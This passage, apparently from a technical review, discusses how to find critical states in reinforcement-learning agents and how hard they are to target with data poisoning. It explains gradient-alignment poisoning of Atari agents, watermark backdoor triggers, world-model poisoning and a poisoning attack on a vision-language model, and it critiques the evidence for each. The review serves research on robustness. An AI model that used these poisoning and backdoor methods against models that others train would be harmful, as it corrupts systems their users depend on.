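Some methods work from recorded games, without replacing any actions. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trains a model to predict the final reward from the states and actions in an episode. The last part of the model is a linear regression with one weight for each time step, and a large weight means the step matters a lot for the prediction.

A step can help predict the result without affecting it. In a Pong episode the agent lost, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, in which the agent missed the ball. Once the ball is out of reach, the frame predicts the lost point perfectly, but no action can change the outcome.

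To test their method, EDGE, Guo and colleagues took the 30 time steps it ranked highest across 2,000 winning episodes and forced random actions at those steps in 500 new games. The Pong agent's win rate fell by 65 percentage points, compared with 20 to 30 points when four other methods chose the steps. In two simulated physics games, EDGE's lead over the best alternative was only one or two points, which is within the margin of error.

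Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, use only video frames and returns. Their system, the Deep State Identifier, combines a predictor, which estimates the return from a video, with a detector, which gives each frame a weight between 0 and 1. The detector is trained to keep the total weight small while letting the predictor still work on the weighted frames and making it fail on whatever the detector leaves out. In a maze with a locked room, the detector gave an average weight of 0.88 to frames around opening the locked door with the key, and 0.51 to frames around trying the door without the key.

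Liu and colleagues then changed the Pong agent's actions in the 30 states with the highest weights, in episodes of 200 steps. The win rate fell by 78 percentage points, or by 86 when they trained the detector on several agents. They compare this with a fall of 65 points for EDGE, but they took that figure from Guo and colleagues instead of rerunning the method. The two set-ups may not be comparable, since changing actions in 30 randomly chosen states lowered their own agent's win rate by 55 points. Their tests on agents that the detector had never seen are more informative. The table shows the fall in win rate in percentage points.

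| Agent under attack | 30 random states | Detector trained on one agent | Detector trained on several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 55 | 78 | 86 |
| New random seed | 63 | 31 | 85 |
| Different amount of training | 50 | 31 | 84 |
| Different network design | 50 | 40 | 77 |

A detector trained on one agent did worse than random choice when Liu and colleagues tested it on another. A detector trained on several agents worked almost as well on most new agents as on those it was trained on. This suggests that many of the important moments in Pong are the same for different agents, but that recordings of a single agent are not enough to find them. These results do not show that the agents would choose the same actions at those moments.

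### Learning where random actions do no harm

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, go back to replacing actions. They train a second network that uses the state at each step to decide whether to replace the agent's action with a random one. The network is trained to keep the agent's total reward the same while replacing at least a set share of the actions. Without this minimum share, it could keep the reward the same by replacing nothing. The important steps are those where it keeps the agent's action. Across ten games, the agents' total reward changed by 5% on average and 15% at most.

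Replacing the Pong agent's actions with random ones at the 10% of steps that StateMask rated most important lowered its win rate by 85 points. The win rate fell by 63 points when EDGE chose the steps and by 36 when they were chosen by a measure close to highest minus mean. In the card game DouDizhu, the falls were 30, 0.3 and 25 points respectively. The methods differed much less in Connect 4, where the fall was 35 points with StateMask and 33 with EDGE. Cheng and colleagues attribute EDGE's failure in DouDizhu to the length of the episodes. They also acknowledge that StateMask may miss important states if a helpful replacement in one state offsets a harmful replacement in another.

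*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups EDGE and the Deep State Identifier with HXP, a method that looks for the actions in a sequence that contributed most to a particular outcome, such as winning or failing. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects critical states in six games and makes the agent act randomly in them. In the game Sumo-Human, the agent failed 65% of the time without interference, 68% with random actions at randomly chosen states, and 88% with the same number of random actions at the critical states.

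Tests of this kind replace actions only in the states that a method picks, so they can show whether those states are important but not how many important states the method missed. Grushin and colleagues criticize earlier evaluations for this, so they picked half of their own moments at random.

### Random actions and chosen actions

Nearly all of these methods use random replacements, whereas a poisoner picks the target action. The expected loss from one random action is the average over all actions, and a poisoner may pick an action that is much worse than average. For the car on an empty road, the average loss from a random action is 0.09, but the loss from the swerve is 0.90.

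If no action is better than the agent's own, the worst loss is at most the average loss times the number of actions. The car example reaches this limit, since it has ten actions and its worst loss is ten times the average. Seaquest has eighteen actions, so its worst loss could be up to eighteen times the average. If some actions are better than the agent's own, this limit doesn't apply, because gains and losses can cancel out and leave an average near 0.

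Sampling can hide the problem completely. Ten random actions in the car would miss the swerve 35% of the time. Every trial would then show a loss of 0, so the margin of error would be 0 and the program would stop. Its estimate would be within the intended 0.2 of the correct average, 0.09, but it would not show that one action causes a loss of 0.90.

The gap between the effects of random actions and an attacker's chosen action can widen over several steps. If a paddle moves left, stays or moves right at random for 16 steps, its moves mostly cancel out and it typically ends up three or four positions from where it started. An attacker who makes it move right every time shifts it by 16 positions. Random actions can also cause a larger loss than the attacker's chosen action, if that action happens to be harmless.

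Grushin and colleagues considered replacing the agent's action with the worst one, but they would have relied on the agent's own estimates to identify it. The action that the agent rates as worst may not be bad at all, so the measured loss could be too low. An earlier two-page paper, *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2023), describes the policy as "potentially unaware of its own failings". This objection does not apply if rerunning the game has shown that the action is bad. Someone could try every action for a single step in an Atari game, but 16 steps allow far too many sequences to try, and a robot arm has infinitely many possible actions even for one step.

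For robot arms, Ciftci and colleagues avoid this problem with SCRIM's second network, which searches for the most harmful small disturbance. They argue that the search is fairly easy because many more actions break a task than improve it. On a real robot, the network needed only 50 practice runs for stacking a cube and 150 for hanging a roll of tape on a hook. Giving high-scoring states more weight in training then raised the success rate from 56% to 76% for the cube and from 56% to 88% for the tape, in 25 attempts each.

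SCRIM's network learns the risk of failure in runs where it disturbs the robot at every step, so a state's score assumes that the disturbances continue afterwards. A poisoner who targets one state leaves the rest of the policy unchanged, so the score does not measure the harm from one planted mistake.

If the target action is known, the researcher can adapt the procedure for true criticality by forcing that action once in place of the n random actions, letting the agent play on, and subtracting the new return from the original one. One rerun is enough if both the game and the agent are deterministic.

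## Forcing one chosen action in two Atari games

Rerunning a game with one action changed shows how much harm a planted mistake would do, but not how hard the mistake is to plant. Foley and colleagues studied that difficulty in an experiment they presented at a 2021 workshop of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. They poisoned agents that play Breakout and Seaquest, a game in which the player steers a submarine and shoots at enemies. In the Breakout state they targeted, well-trained agents chose different actions, which the researchers took as a sign that the choice didn't matter and an attack would be easy. In the Seaquest state, most agents favoured one action, so the researchers thought the choice was important and an attack would be harder. The results support these predictions only weakly.

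### Gradient alignment

The attacker in this study can change only the pixels of training observations. Earlier targeted attacks on reinforcement learning also altered actions or rewards, which made the data noticeably different from clean data.

The method comes from image classification. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) tried to make a classifier mislabel one particular image. They made small changes to correctly labelled training images, so that training on them moves the network's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the particular image with the wrong label would. Adding that mislabelled image to the training data would be simpler, but a person checking the data would notice it.

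That direction comes from a gradient, which lists how fast a loss rises as each weight increases. Training moves the weights a small step the opposite way. For an agent, two losses matter. The training loss is the one the agent normally minimises. The adversarial loss is −log π(target action | target state), which is small when the agent is likely to take the target action in the target state. With natural logarithms, it is 6.9 if the agent gives that action a probability of 0.1%, and 0.26 at 77%. If g_train and g_adv are the gradients of the two losses, the attacker adjusts the pixels to minimise

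alignment loss = 1 − (g_train · g_adv) / (|g_train| |g_adv|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so the alignment loss is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposed.

Suppose a network has only two weights and g_adv is (1, 0). A clean batch gives g_train = (−0.2, 1), so the alignment loss is 1.20. A training step of size 0.1 raises the adversarial loss by about 0.02. The attacker alters the pixels until g_train is (0.3, 1), which lowers the alignment loss to 0.71. The same step now lowers the adversarial loss by about 0.03. The second component of g_train, which accounts for most of the ordinary learning, remains 1, so the agent still learns to play.

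Geiping and colleagues prove that a step of ordinary training lowers the adversarial loss if the cosine is positive and the step is small enough. Keeping the cosine positive throughout training is difficult because the attacker computes the pixel changes for one set of weights, and training keeps changing those weights. In their image experiments, the average cosine stayed positive with poisoned data and turned negative with clean data.

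Foley and colleagues attacked agents trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which learns action probabilities directly and discards old data once the policy has moved on. Poison made for an earlier policy is therefore useless, and the attacker has to repeat the following steps throughout training:

1. The agent plays and collects a batch of observations, actions and rewards.
2. The attacker reads the agent's current weights and computes g_adv.
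3. The attacker adjusts the pixels in a permitted share of the observations, keeping every colour value within a limit ε of the original, and saves the version with the lowest alignment loss.
4. The agent trains on the altered batch and collects a new one.

Colour values run from 0 to 255, so even a change at the larger limit in the experiments, ε = 8, is very hard to see. Foley and colleagues describe this attack as more realistic than one that controls the agent's rewards and policy. But an attacker who can read the weights at every update and edit the data before the agent learns from it has already broken into the training process. By contrast, Geiping and colleagues needed only one trained network and less than four hours on a graphics processor to poison ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs.

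### Results for the two target states

In each game, Foley and colleagues picked one target state that the agents did not meet in training. For each target action, they trained ten agents under attack and averaged the agents' probabilities for each action in the target state.

In Breakout, the clean agents' choices were spread fairly evenly over the four actions. With ε = 1, the smallest possible change, the attack could decisively induce any of the four without lowering the agents' overall performance.

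In Seaquest, the clean agents gave an average probability of 71.92% to "up-right-fire", which moves the submarine diagonally while shooting. They gave 6.14% to the same move without shooting, 0.10% to left and 0.05% to down. Their average reward per episode was 1,696. The attacker altered 25% of the data.

| Target action | Probability, ε = 1 | Reward, ε = 1 | Probability, ε = 8 | Reward, ε = 8 |
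|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 77% | 1,126 | 93% | 948 |
| Down | 30% | 951 | 66% | 858 |
| Up-right | 76% | 1,979 | 88% | 2,139 |
| Down-left | 79% | 927 | 85% | 842 |

Foley and colleagues conclude that most of the Seaquest attacks needed the larger limit, but this depends on what counts as success. With ε = 1, three of the four target actions already had an average probability above 75%, and only "down" fell well short. The share of altered data is a clearer sign of difficulty. Although Foley and colleagues describe it as a very small fraction, a quarter of the data is a lot compared with image classification. Geiping and colleagues altered only 0.05% of ImageNet, with ε = 8, and changed the target's predicted label in 80% of trials.

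The attack also affected play outside the target state. Agents pushed towards left, down or down-left lost between 34% and 50% of their reward, and one action in a state that never came up in training can hardly account for this. Such a large loss is hard to hide, and the attack only partly fits the definition of targeted poisoning.

Agents pushed towards up-right earned 17% more reward than the clean ones with ε = 1 and 26% more with ε = 8. Foley and colleagues suggest that this attack caused no damage because up-right and up-right-fire differ so little. That could explain why the reward didn't fall, but not why it rose. They don't report how much the reward varied between agents, so the rise may be due to chance.

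None of these rewards measures the harm done by the target action itself. Measuring that would require rerunning the game from the target state. If Foley and colleagues are right that the choice of action in the Breakout state is inconsequential, their most successful attack did almost no harm.

### A watermark that works in any state

In a second experiment, Foley and colleagues used a translucent pattern of vertical lines over a quarter of the screen as a trigger. They trained four Breakout agents for each target action, with 5% of the data altered and ε = 8, and tested them on 1,024 arbitrary states with the trigger added.

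| Target action in Breakout | Average probability with the watermark | Average reward without it |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 98.2% | 236 |
| Fire | 98.1% | 234 |
| Right | 97.2% | 206 |
| Left | 99.5% | 192 |

With averages this high, the target action can have had a probability below 50% in at most 5.5% of cases, even for "right", which had the lowest average of the four. The 1,024 states presumably included some in which the ball was about to arrive and the choice of action mattered a lot. If so, either the watermark overrode the agent's choice in many of those states, or they made up only a small share of the sample.

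This weakens the idea that important choices are hard to change, but only for attacks with a trigger. A watermark adds something to the observation that the agent doesn't otherwise see, so the network can learn to respond to it without changing what it does in the same state when the watermark is absent. An attack on a specific state has no such marker.

The watermark attack also worked in Seaquest, where it again lowered the agents' ordinary scores. The scores fell further the more the target action differed from up-right-fire.

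### The failed black-box attack

Foley and colleagues also computed the poison with one Breakout agent and used it on another whose weights the attacker could not read. They altered every observation, with ε = 8, but the attack failed for all four target actions. When the target was "do nothing", for example, the victim gave "fire" a probability of 100%. The result looks like that of an attack with no effect. If four agents each picked one of four actions at random, there would be a 32% chance that none matched its target.

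Poisoned images transfer between networks much better. Geiping and colleagues made poison with a single network and tested it on newly initialised ones, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The poison succeeded in 91% of trials when they accounted for the random shifts and crops that victims commonly apply to their training images, and in 33% when they didn't. Transfer to other network designs was less reliable. In a benchmark with a tighter limit on pixel changes, poison made with one design succeeded 45% of the time on that design, 36% on a similar one and 8% on a third. Making the poison with a mixture of all three designs raised the success rate on the third to 35%.

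Foley and colleagues suggest using several agents in the same way. They also suspect that their two agents were at different stages of training. This problem is harder to avoid in reinforcement learning than in classification. Classifiers trained on the same stored images receive the same poison, whatever their weights, but an online agent generates its own data, so the attacker's practice agent and the victim soon learn from different observations.

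Changing rewards may avoid part of this problem, because a higher reward encourages an action in any agent, while the effect of a pixel change depends on that agent's weights. In *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Singh (2023) report steering agents towards various target policies by altering rewards, without knowing the environment's dynamics or the learning algorithm.

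### Is agreement the reason?

Foley and colleagues suggest that agreement indicates that a choice matters, and that the choice is therefore harder to change. They did not test either suggestion separately.

The paper's measure of agreement is ambiguous because it averages action probabilities over agents. An even spread over four Breakout actions could mean that every agent is undecided, or that each agent is certain but they prefer different actions. The black-box test suggests the second explanation, although its agents had trained on altered data. In each of the four cases, the victim gave one action a probability of 100%, and that action was different each time. A certain agent should be harder to push towards a new action than an undecided one, whether or not other agents share its preference, because their preferences don't affect its weights.

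The attack results have the same problem. An average of 30% for "down" could mean that the attack worked partially on all ten agents, or that it worked completely on three and failed on seven.

Actions with the same effect also make agreement harder to interpret. In Breakout, the "fire" button starts the game. Once the ball is in play, pressing it should have the same effect as doing nothing, so a split between those two actions isn't evidence of how much the choice matters. In Seaquest, up-right and up-right-fire move the submarine the same way, and together they received 78% of the clean agents' probability.

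The comparison also covers only two states, which differ in more than agreement. Seaquest has 18 actions and requires more complex behaviour than Breakout. Foley and colleagues tried to induce every action in Breakout, but in Seaquest they picked some very different from up-right-fire to make the attack harder. Any of these differences could explain why Seaquest was harder. A fairer test would attack many states in one game, some with high agreement and some with low, using the same poisoning budget and the same rule for choosing target actions.

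The Seaquest results do allow a comparison within one state, and there the clean agents' preferences did not determine how hard each action was to induce. Up-right started with about sixty times the probability of left, but the two ended up almost level with ε = 1, and left was ahead with ε = 8. Down was much harder to induce than left even though both started at about the same probability, so the fact that clean agents rarely chose down does not fully explain the difficulty.

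### Resistance from similar states

Another problem with the idea that important choices resist poisoning is that the agents never encountered the target states in training. An agent learns to avoid a serious mistake by making it and losing reward, which could not happen in those states. Any resistance had to come from what the agents learned in other states.

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, give an approximate formula for how training on one state affects another. If a policy network trains on state s, its output in a different state s′ changes by roughly

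step size × k(s′, s) × learning signal in s

Here k(s′, s) is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output in s′ and in s. It is large and positive when the network uses the same weights in the same way for both states. The learning signal is how strongly the agent's experience in s favours changing the action there.

Suppose the target state is NEAR, the target action is "stay", and the agent often meets other states in which the ball is about to arrive. Poisoning that makes "stay" more likely in NEAR will probably make it more likely in those states too. The agent then misses some balls, loses reward and learns to move left again. Since k is large, this correction carries over to NEAR. In states like FAR, "stay" reduces reward by only 0.01, so there is very little to correct.

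This would make important choices harder to change, but the protection depends on how much the choice matters in the similar states the agent visits, not in the target state itself. An emergency unlike anything in training would have almost no protection, however much depended on the action. Agreement between separately trained agents might therefore be a better predictor than importance of how hard a choice is to change. Such agents can agree about a state they have never visited only if their experience in other states leads them to the same action, or if their shared network design happens to favour it. In the first case, that experience would also make the choice harder to change by poisoning.

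No one has tested this explanation on the Seaquest agents. Their lower scores suggest that the poison spread to states they visited and that any correction was too weak to undo it. PPO's safeguard would not help much, because it limits how far an update can move the policy but checks this only on the data in the batch. Tang and Berseth list breaches of this limit among the problems caused by changes to the policy in states outside the batch.

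Evidence from ordinary training supports some of this reasoning. In Schaul and colleagues' experiments, the updates that changed the preferred action in about a tenth of states used batches of only 32 transitions, so nearly all of those changes happened in states outside the batch. The changes became far less common when they replaced the deep network with a linear one. Larger action gaps also went with fewer changes, as one would expect if important choices were more stable. But each data point in that comparison is one stage of one training run on one game, so it doesn't show that the important states within one agent are the stable ones. The changes were also accidental, whereas an attacker pushes in the same direction at every update.

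### Later attacks that use gradient matching

Later researchers have used gradient alignment, also called gradient matching, for other goals. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) attack agents that plan with a world model, a network that predicts the outcome of each action. The attacker first searches for a slightly inaccurate world model that would lead the agent to plan badly, then changes the recorded outcomes in 10% of 5,000 stored transitions so that further training on them moves the agent's world model towards this inaccurate one.

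In the main test, the attack cut the average return of a simulated running dog from 637 to 478 and that of a walking humanoid from 868 to 775. The return of a running cheetah fell only from 838 to 806. In ten of twelve tasks, the attack did more damage than random changes to the data. These figures come from settings that make the attack harder to detect, and looser settings generally caused larger losses.

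Most of Hu and colleagues' tests assume that the attacker can read the agent's weights, though they also report preliminary success in transferring poison from one agent to another that encodes its observations differently. Foley and colleagues had to keep up with a changing policy, but Hu and colleagues' attacker doesn't, because the data is stored. Hu and colleagues aim to lower the return in general and list the lack of targeted manipulation as a limitation, so their results don't show whether some actions are harder to force than others. Kalra and colleagues induce a chosen action in agents that imitate demonstrations, but they use visible patches as triggers instead of gradient matching.

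The closest recent counterpart to forcing one chosen action is an attack on models that answer questions about images. Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, poison the training stage in which such a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In one task, the attacker wants the model to identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden. The attacker makes imperceptible changes to some training images but does not change the questions, the answers or which answer is labeled better. The attack succeeded up to 98% of the time with 2% of the data poisoned, and some of the poison transferred between models.

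Jian and Yang track the attack through a preference margin, the average difference between the model's scores for the correct answer and for the attacker's answer. The scores are log probabilities, adjusted for the length of the answer, and the attack has to push the margin below 0. For one small training step, they derive

new margin ≈ old margin − step size × g_margin · (g_clean + g_poison)

where g_margin is the gradient of the margin, and g_clean and g_poison are the training gradients of the clean and poisoned data. The attacker controls only g_poison. A model with a large starting margin needs more steps or better-aligned poison, and if the clean data pushes the margin up, the poison has to outweigh that as well. This formula separates two possible sources of resistance in an agent: how strongly it already prefers its own action, and how strongly clean experience from other states reinforces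 that preference. The return that the agent would lose by switching does not appear in the formula, and can affect the difficulty only through one of those two.

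## Whether agreement among trained models predicts how hard they are to poison

Foley and colleagues took agreement among trained agents as a sign that a choice is hard to change, but they attacked only one state in each game. The closest large test of this idea used image classifiers instead of agents. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that images which clean models labelled consistently throughout training were much harder to poison than those they labelled inconsistently. But the pattern was weak for randomly chosen images and did not hold on a harder dataset.

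### How agreement depends on the action gap

To measure agreement in a state, show that state to M separately trained, high-performing agents, note which action each one prefers, and take the largest share:

agreement(s) = max over actions a of (number of agents that prefer a in s) / M

If seven of ten agents prefer left, two prefer stay and one prefers right, agreement is 70%. Eaton and colleagues instead report the share of pairs of agents that prefer the same action, which would be 49% here.

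Agreement should rise with the action gap, because errors in the estimated action values are less likely to reverse a large gap. Suppose each estimate equals the true value plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, and all the errors are independent. The difference between two estimates then has a standard deviation of σ√2, since the variances add up. The probability that an agent ranks the best action above the runner-up is

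Φ(action gap / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The table uses σ = 0.1 and considers only the best two actions.

| Action gap | Chance that an agent prefers the best action | Chance that ten agents all do | Average return lost through wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (FAR) | 53% | 0.2% | 0.005 |
| 0.10 | 76% | 6% | 0.024 |
| 0.20 | 92% | 44% | 0.016 |
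| 0.30 | 98% | 84% | 0.005 |
| 0.80 (NEAR) | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 0 |

With the third action included, agreement in FAR is lower still. About 38% of agents would prefer left, 33% stay and 29% right.

In the last column, wrong choices reduce return the most when the gap is about as large as the errors, which matches the argument in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015). Agreement among trained models is only moderate at such gaps.

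The formula depends on the gap relative to σ, and in Atari games the gaps can be tiny. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent trained on Seaquest whose action values averaged 15 and whose action gaps averaged 0.04. If each estimate had an independent error of 1% of that average value, an agent would rank the best two actions correctly only 57% of the time at that gap.

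The errors are unlikely to be independent, though. One network estimates all the values in a state, so all actions share part of the error, which cancels out when the agent compares them. If the errors for the best two actions in FAR had a correlation of 0.99, the chance of preferring left would rise from 53% to 76%, even though the choice would matter no more than before.

Network design can also change the action gap. Nagarajan and colleagues added a layer that makes the actions in a state share part of their estimated value. This layer increased the action gap relative to the average action value in a large majority of 57 Atari games. Agents with and without it might therefore show different levels of agreement in the same state.

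### High agreement with little at stake, and the reverse

A small group of agents can agree by luck. If ten out of ten agents prefer the same action, the share that prefer it among all agents the same training method could produce may still be as low as 74% (a one-sided 95% confidence bound), because 0.74^10 is about 0.05. In the model above, a share of 74% corresponds to an action gap of only about 0.09. Showing with the same confidence that the share is at least 95% would take 59 agents, all preferring the same action.

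Training more agents would not help distinguish large gaps, because agreement hardly rises once it is close to 100%. Gaps of 0.30 and 0.80 give almost the same agreement, although a mistake at 0.80 is more than twice as bad.

Agreement is lower when several actions are equally good, because agents differ in which one they prefer. In the version of NEAR with a second button for moving left, about half the agents would prefer each button, so agreement would be about 50%, roughly what the two-action formula gives for FAR. Counting buttons with the same effect as one action solves this, but it requires identifying those buttons in each state.

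Conversely, shared training habits can make agents agree in states where the choice of action hardly matters. Eaton and colleagues, for example, rounded action values to multiples of 0.4, and the same rounding would make all three values in FAR 0.8. If every agent breaks ties by taking the first action on the list, agents with accurate estimates will all choose left, and would still do so if left were slightly the worst of the three.

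Hussing and colleagues also raised agreement by changing the training method. Their agents choose actions with a softmax whose temperature rises when the agent's value estimates are uncertain, which makes the action probabilities more even. They prove that if two agents' estimates in a state differ by at most d and both agents use a temperature of at least d/κ, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their action probabilities is at most 2κ. This divergence is 0 when the probabilities are identical. Across 18 simulated control tasks, the method reduced the divergence between separately trained agents by about a factor of 100. Because the method changed agreement on the same tasks, agreement can be compared between states only if the agents share a training method.

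Agents can even agree on a bad action. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* explains that errors spread from state to state during training, so a clearly worse action can look best if it leads to a part of the game that the agent overrates. If the training method causes the same overestimate in every run, all the agents will make the same mistake. Leaving out low-scoring agents excludes such cases only if the mistake noticeably lowers an agent's score.

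### A test with 72,000 attacks on image classifiers

Studies of targeted poisoning usually attack randomly chosen images and report the average success rate. Xu and colleagues argue that the average hides large differences between images. They first attacked 100 photographs of planes from CIFAR-10, trying eight times to induce each of the nine wrong labels for each image. The average success rate was 79%. The attack succeeded every time for 59% of the 900 combinations of image and label, but less than 40% of the time for 17% of them.

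To predict which images are hard to poison, they trained classifiers on clean data and recorded the label each one gave the image after every epoch, which is one pass through the training data. They used 100 training runs of 40 epochs, giving 4,000 predictions per image. Ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) is the share of these predictions that are correct:

EPA = (1/MN) Σₘ Σₙ 1[prediction of run m after epoch n = correct label]

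Here M is the number of runs, N is the number of epochs, and the term in brackets is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. The dominant prediction score (DPS) is the share of predictions that match the most frequently predicted label, whether or not that label is correct. An image that every model mislabels as a dog at every epoch has an EPA of 0 and a DPS of 1.

DPS is the same measure as agreement among agents, defined above, but with labels in place of actions and with one other difference. DPS also averages over epochs, including early ones in which the classifiers are still poor, whereas agreement among agents includes only agents that have finished training and play well.

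For the main test, Xu and colleagues took the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each of the ten classes. For each image, they tried to induce each of the nine wrong labels in eight training runs, for a total of 72,000 attacks. The attacker used gradient alignment and altered 1% of the training images. For planes, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on high-EPA images and 93.83% of the time on low-EPA images. High-EPA images were harder to poison in the other classes too.

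Part of this difference could come from mistakes the clean models already make. They often mislabel low-EPA images, and an attack counts as a success if the model already gives the target label. In a later analysis, Xu and colleagues removed 1,135 of the 9,000 image-label combinations for this reason. These cases probably have little effect on the main result. Even if attacks toward two of the nine labels had succeeded without poisoning on every low-EPA plane, attacks toward the other seven would still have averaged 92% success.

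The difference depends on the poisoning budget. The table shows success rates for images of dogs, which are easy to poison at the standard budget.

| Share of training images altered | High EPA | Low EPA |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.75% | 96% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 74% | 96% |
| 0.25% | 59% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 66% |

With a large budget, nearly every attack on dogs succeeds and EPA predicts very little. In another test, with ten images in each group, the attacker needed about 50 times the budget to succeed about as often on high-EPA images as on low-EPA images. Altering 5% of the training images gave a success rate of 73% on the high-EPA images, while altering 0.1% gave 70% on the low-EPA images.

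### Agreement at the end of training is not enough

Two further results suggest that agreement among finished models is a poor substitute for EPA. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues started from a network trained on other images and trained only its last layer on CIFAR-10. They tested only images that all 100 clean models labelled correctly after the last epoch, so the finished models agreed fully on every image. They then compared images with high and low EPA, calculated here from the probability the models assigned to the correct label instead of from their top choice. The feature collision attack succeeded 1% of the time on high-EPA images and 28% on low-EPA ones. The rates for the bullseye polytope attack were 50% and 95%.

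The other result concerns confidence, the probability that a trained model assigns to the correct label. Xu and colleagues tried to make a model label planes as birds, and compared two groups of images for which confidence was almost the same.

| Group | Average EPA | Average final confidence | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| High EPA | 0.996 | 99.85% | 47% |
| Lower EPA | 0.925 | 99.99% | 91% |

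They conclude that final confidence does not predict how hard an image is to poison. The evidence supports a narrower claim, because they included lower-EPA images only if the confidence was above 98%. The comparison shows that high final confidence does not guarantee resistance, but it doesn't show whether an image with 60% confidence is easier to poison than one with 99%.

This means that even when all trained agents choose the same action in a state, that action could be much harder to change in some states than in others. If the same pattern holds for agents, some of this difference would show in how early and how steadily they settled on the action.

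### Randomly chosen images and a harder dataset

Comparing the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring of 1,000 test images in each class leaves out the middle 90%. When Xu and colleagues instead picked 200 plane images at random, the correlations between each score and the success rate were much weaker.

| Attack | Correlation with EPA | Correlation with DPS |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment | −0.144 | −0.095 |
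| Bullseye polytope | −0.511 | −0.390 |

The correlations are negative, as expected, so higher scores go with lower success rates. But with a correlation of −0.144, EPA accounts for only about 2% of the variation in success between images, and with 200 images, a correlation of −0.095 is indistinguishable from zero. For bullseye polytope, EPA accounts for about 26% of the variation and DPS for about 15%.

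These figures may understate the relationship because a correlation coefficient measures how well a straight line fits the data. In a test on another network design, VGG-13, with two target labels, gradient alignment succeeded 9% and 22% of the time on high-EPA images, 97% and 78% on medium-EPA images, and 100% on low-EPA images. Most of the resistance was in the high-EPA images. EPA could still help find a few very resistant images, but it is of little help in ranking typical ones.

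DPS is less accurate partly because the most common label can be wrong. Among the 20% of images with the highest DPS, the most common label was correct for 99.6%. Among the lowest 20%, it was correct for only about 46%.

On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and only 500 training images in each, EPA did not predict poisoning difficulty. Xu and colleagues attacked images from one class, using two target labels and altering 0.05% of the training images.

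| EPA | Gradient alignment, label 1 | Gradient alignment, label 2 | Bullseye polytope, label 1 | Bullseye polytope, label 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 66% | 78% | 72% | 59% |
| Middle | 84% | 94% | 63% | 69% |
| Low | 25% | 53% | 34% | 75% |

In three of the four columns, the low-EPA images were the hardest to poison, the reverse of the result on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, meaning the classifiers had not learned the classes well enough for their predictions during training to be informative. These results cover only one class, but the reversal is large enough to take seriously.

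### Difficulty depends on the output the attacker wants

EPA and DPS give each image a single score, but the success rate for one image can vary greatly with the target label. Xu and colleagues therefore also define the poisoning distance. They take the gradient of a clean model's loss for the target image with the attacker's label. The poisoning distance is the smallest step against this gradient that makes the model give the image that label. A binary search finds the distances for all nine labels in about a second, without any poisoning or retraining.

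For an agent, the calculation would use the target state and the target action. Suppose a simple policy gives left, stay and right probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% in some state. It scores each action by a weighted sum of the state's features, scaled so the feature vector has length 1, and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. A step of size η raises the target action's score by η(1 − p), where p is the target action's probability, and lowers each other action's score by η times that action's probability.

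- If the target is stay, it starts ln(90/9) = 2.30 behind left. The difference shrinks by 0.91 + 0.90 = 1.81 per unit of step size, so the poisoning distance is 1.27.
- If the target is right, it starts ln(90/1) = 4.50 behind. The difference shrinks by 0.99 + 0.90 = 1.89 per unit, so the distance is 2.38.

The agents' agreement on "left" would be the same in both cases. In a deep network, the distance also depends on how strongly the weights affect each action's score, so two equally unlikely actions can have different distances. That might help explain why "down" was much harder to induce than "left" in the Seaquest state, although no one has calculated the distances for those agents.

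Xu and colleagues tested the measure on CIFAR-10 by comparing, for each true class, the target label that was easiest to induce with the one that was hardest. The easiest label had the shorter average distance, as predicted, in eight of the ten classes. For ships, the easiest label had a distance of 0.085 and a success rate of 93%, compared with 0.119 and 67% for the hardest. Horses were an exception, with a distance of 0.137 for the easiest label and 0.106 for the hardest. Distances also varied so much between images that the ranges for easy and hard labels overlapped heavily.

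A second measure gives a lower bound on the share of data that must be poisoned to reach the weights from the step above. It is based on how strongly the clean data would pull the model away from those weights, since the poison has to cancel that pull. It also ranked the two labels correctly in eight of ten classes. The average bounds were between 0.04% and 0.34%, all below the 1% that the attacker altered, yet many attacks still failed. Meeting the bound is necessary for reaching those particular weights, but it doesn't guarantee success.

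### What carries over to agents

The classifier results make it more plausible that some states are much harder to poison than others, and that clean training runs can help identify which ones. The results cover attacks on one particular input, like those on the Breakout and Seaquest states. Xu and colleagues exclude attacks that use a trigger because the difficulty of those attacks depends largely on the trigger.

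The specific measures are harder to transfer to agents. An image has one correct label, while a state may have several good actions, so EPA has no direct equivalent and DPS can be misleading. In the version of NEAR with two buttons for moving left, DPS would be about 50%, which suggests an easy target. Switching an agent from one of those buttons to the other may be easy, but it would be harmless, and switching the agent to "right" could be much harder. Poisoning distance handles this case better because it depends on the target action.

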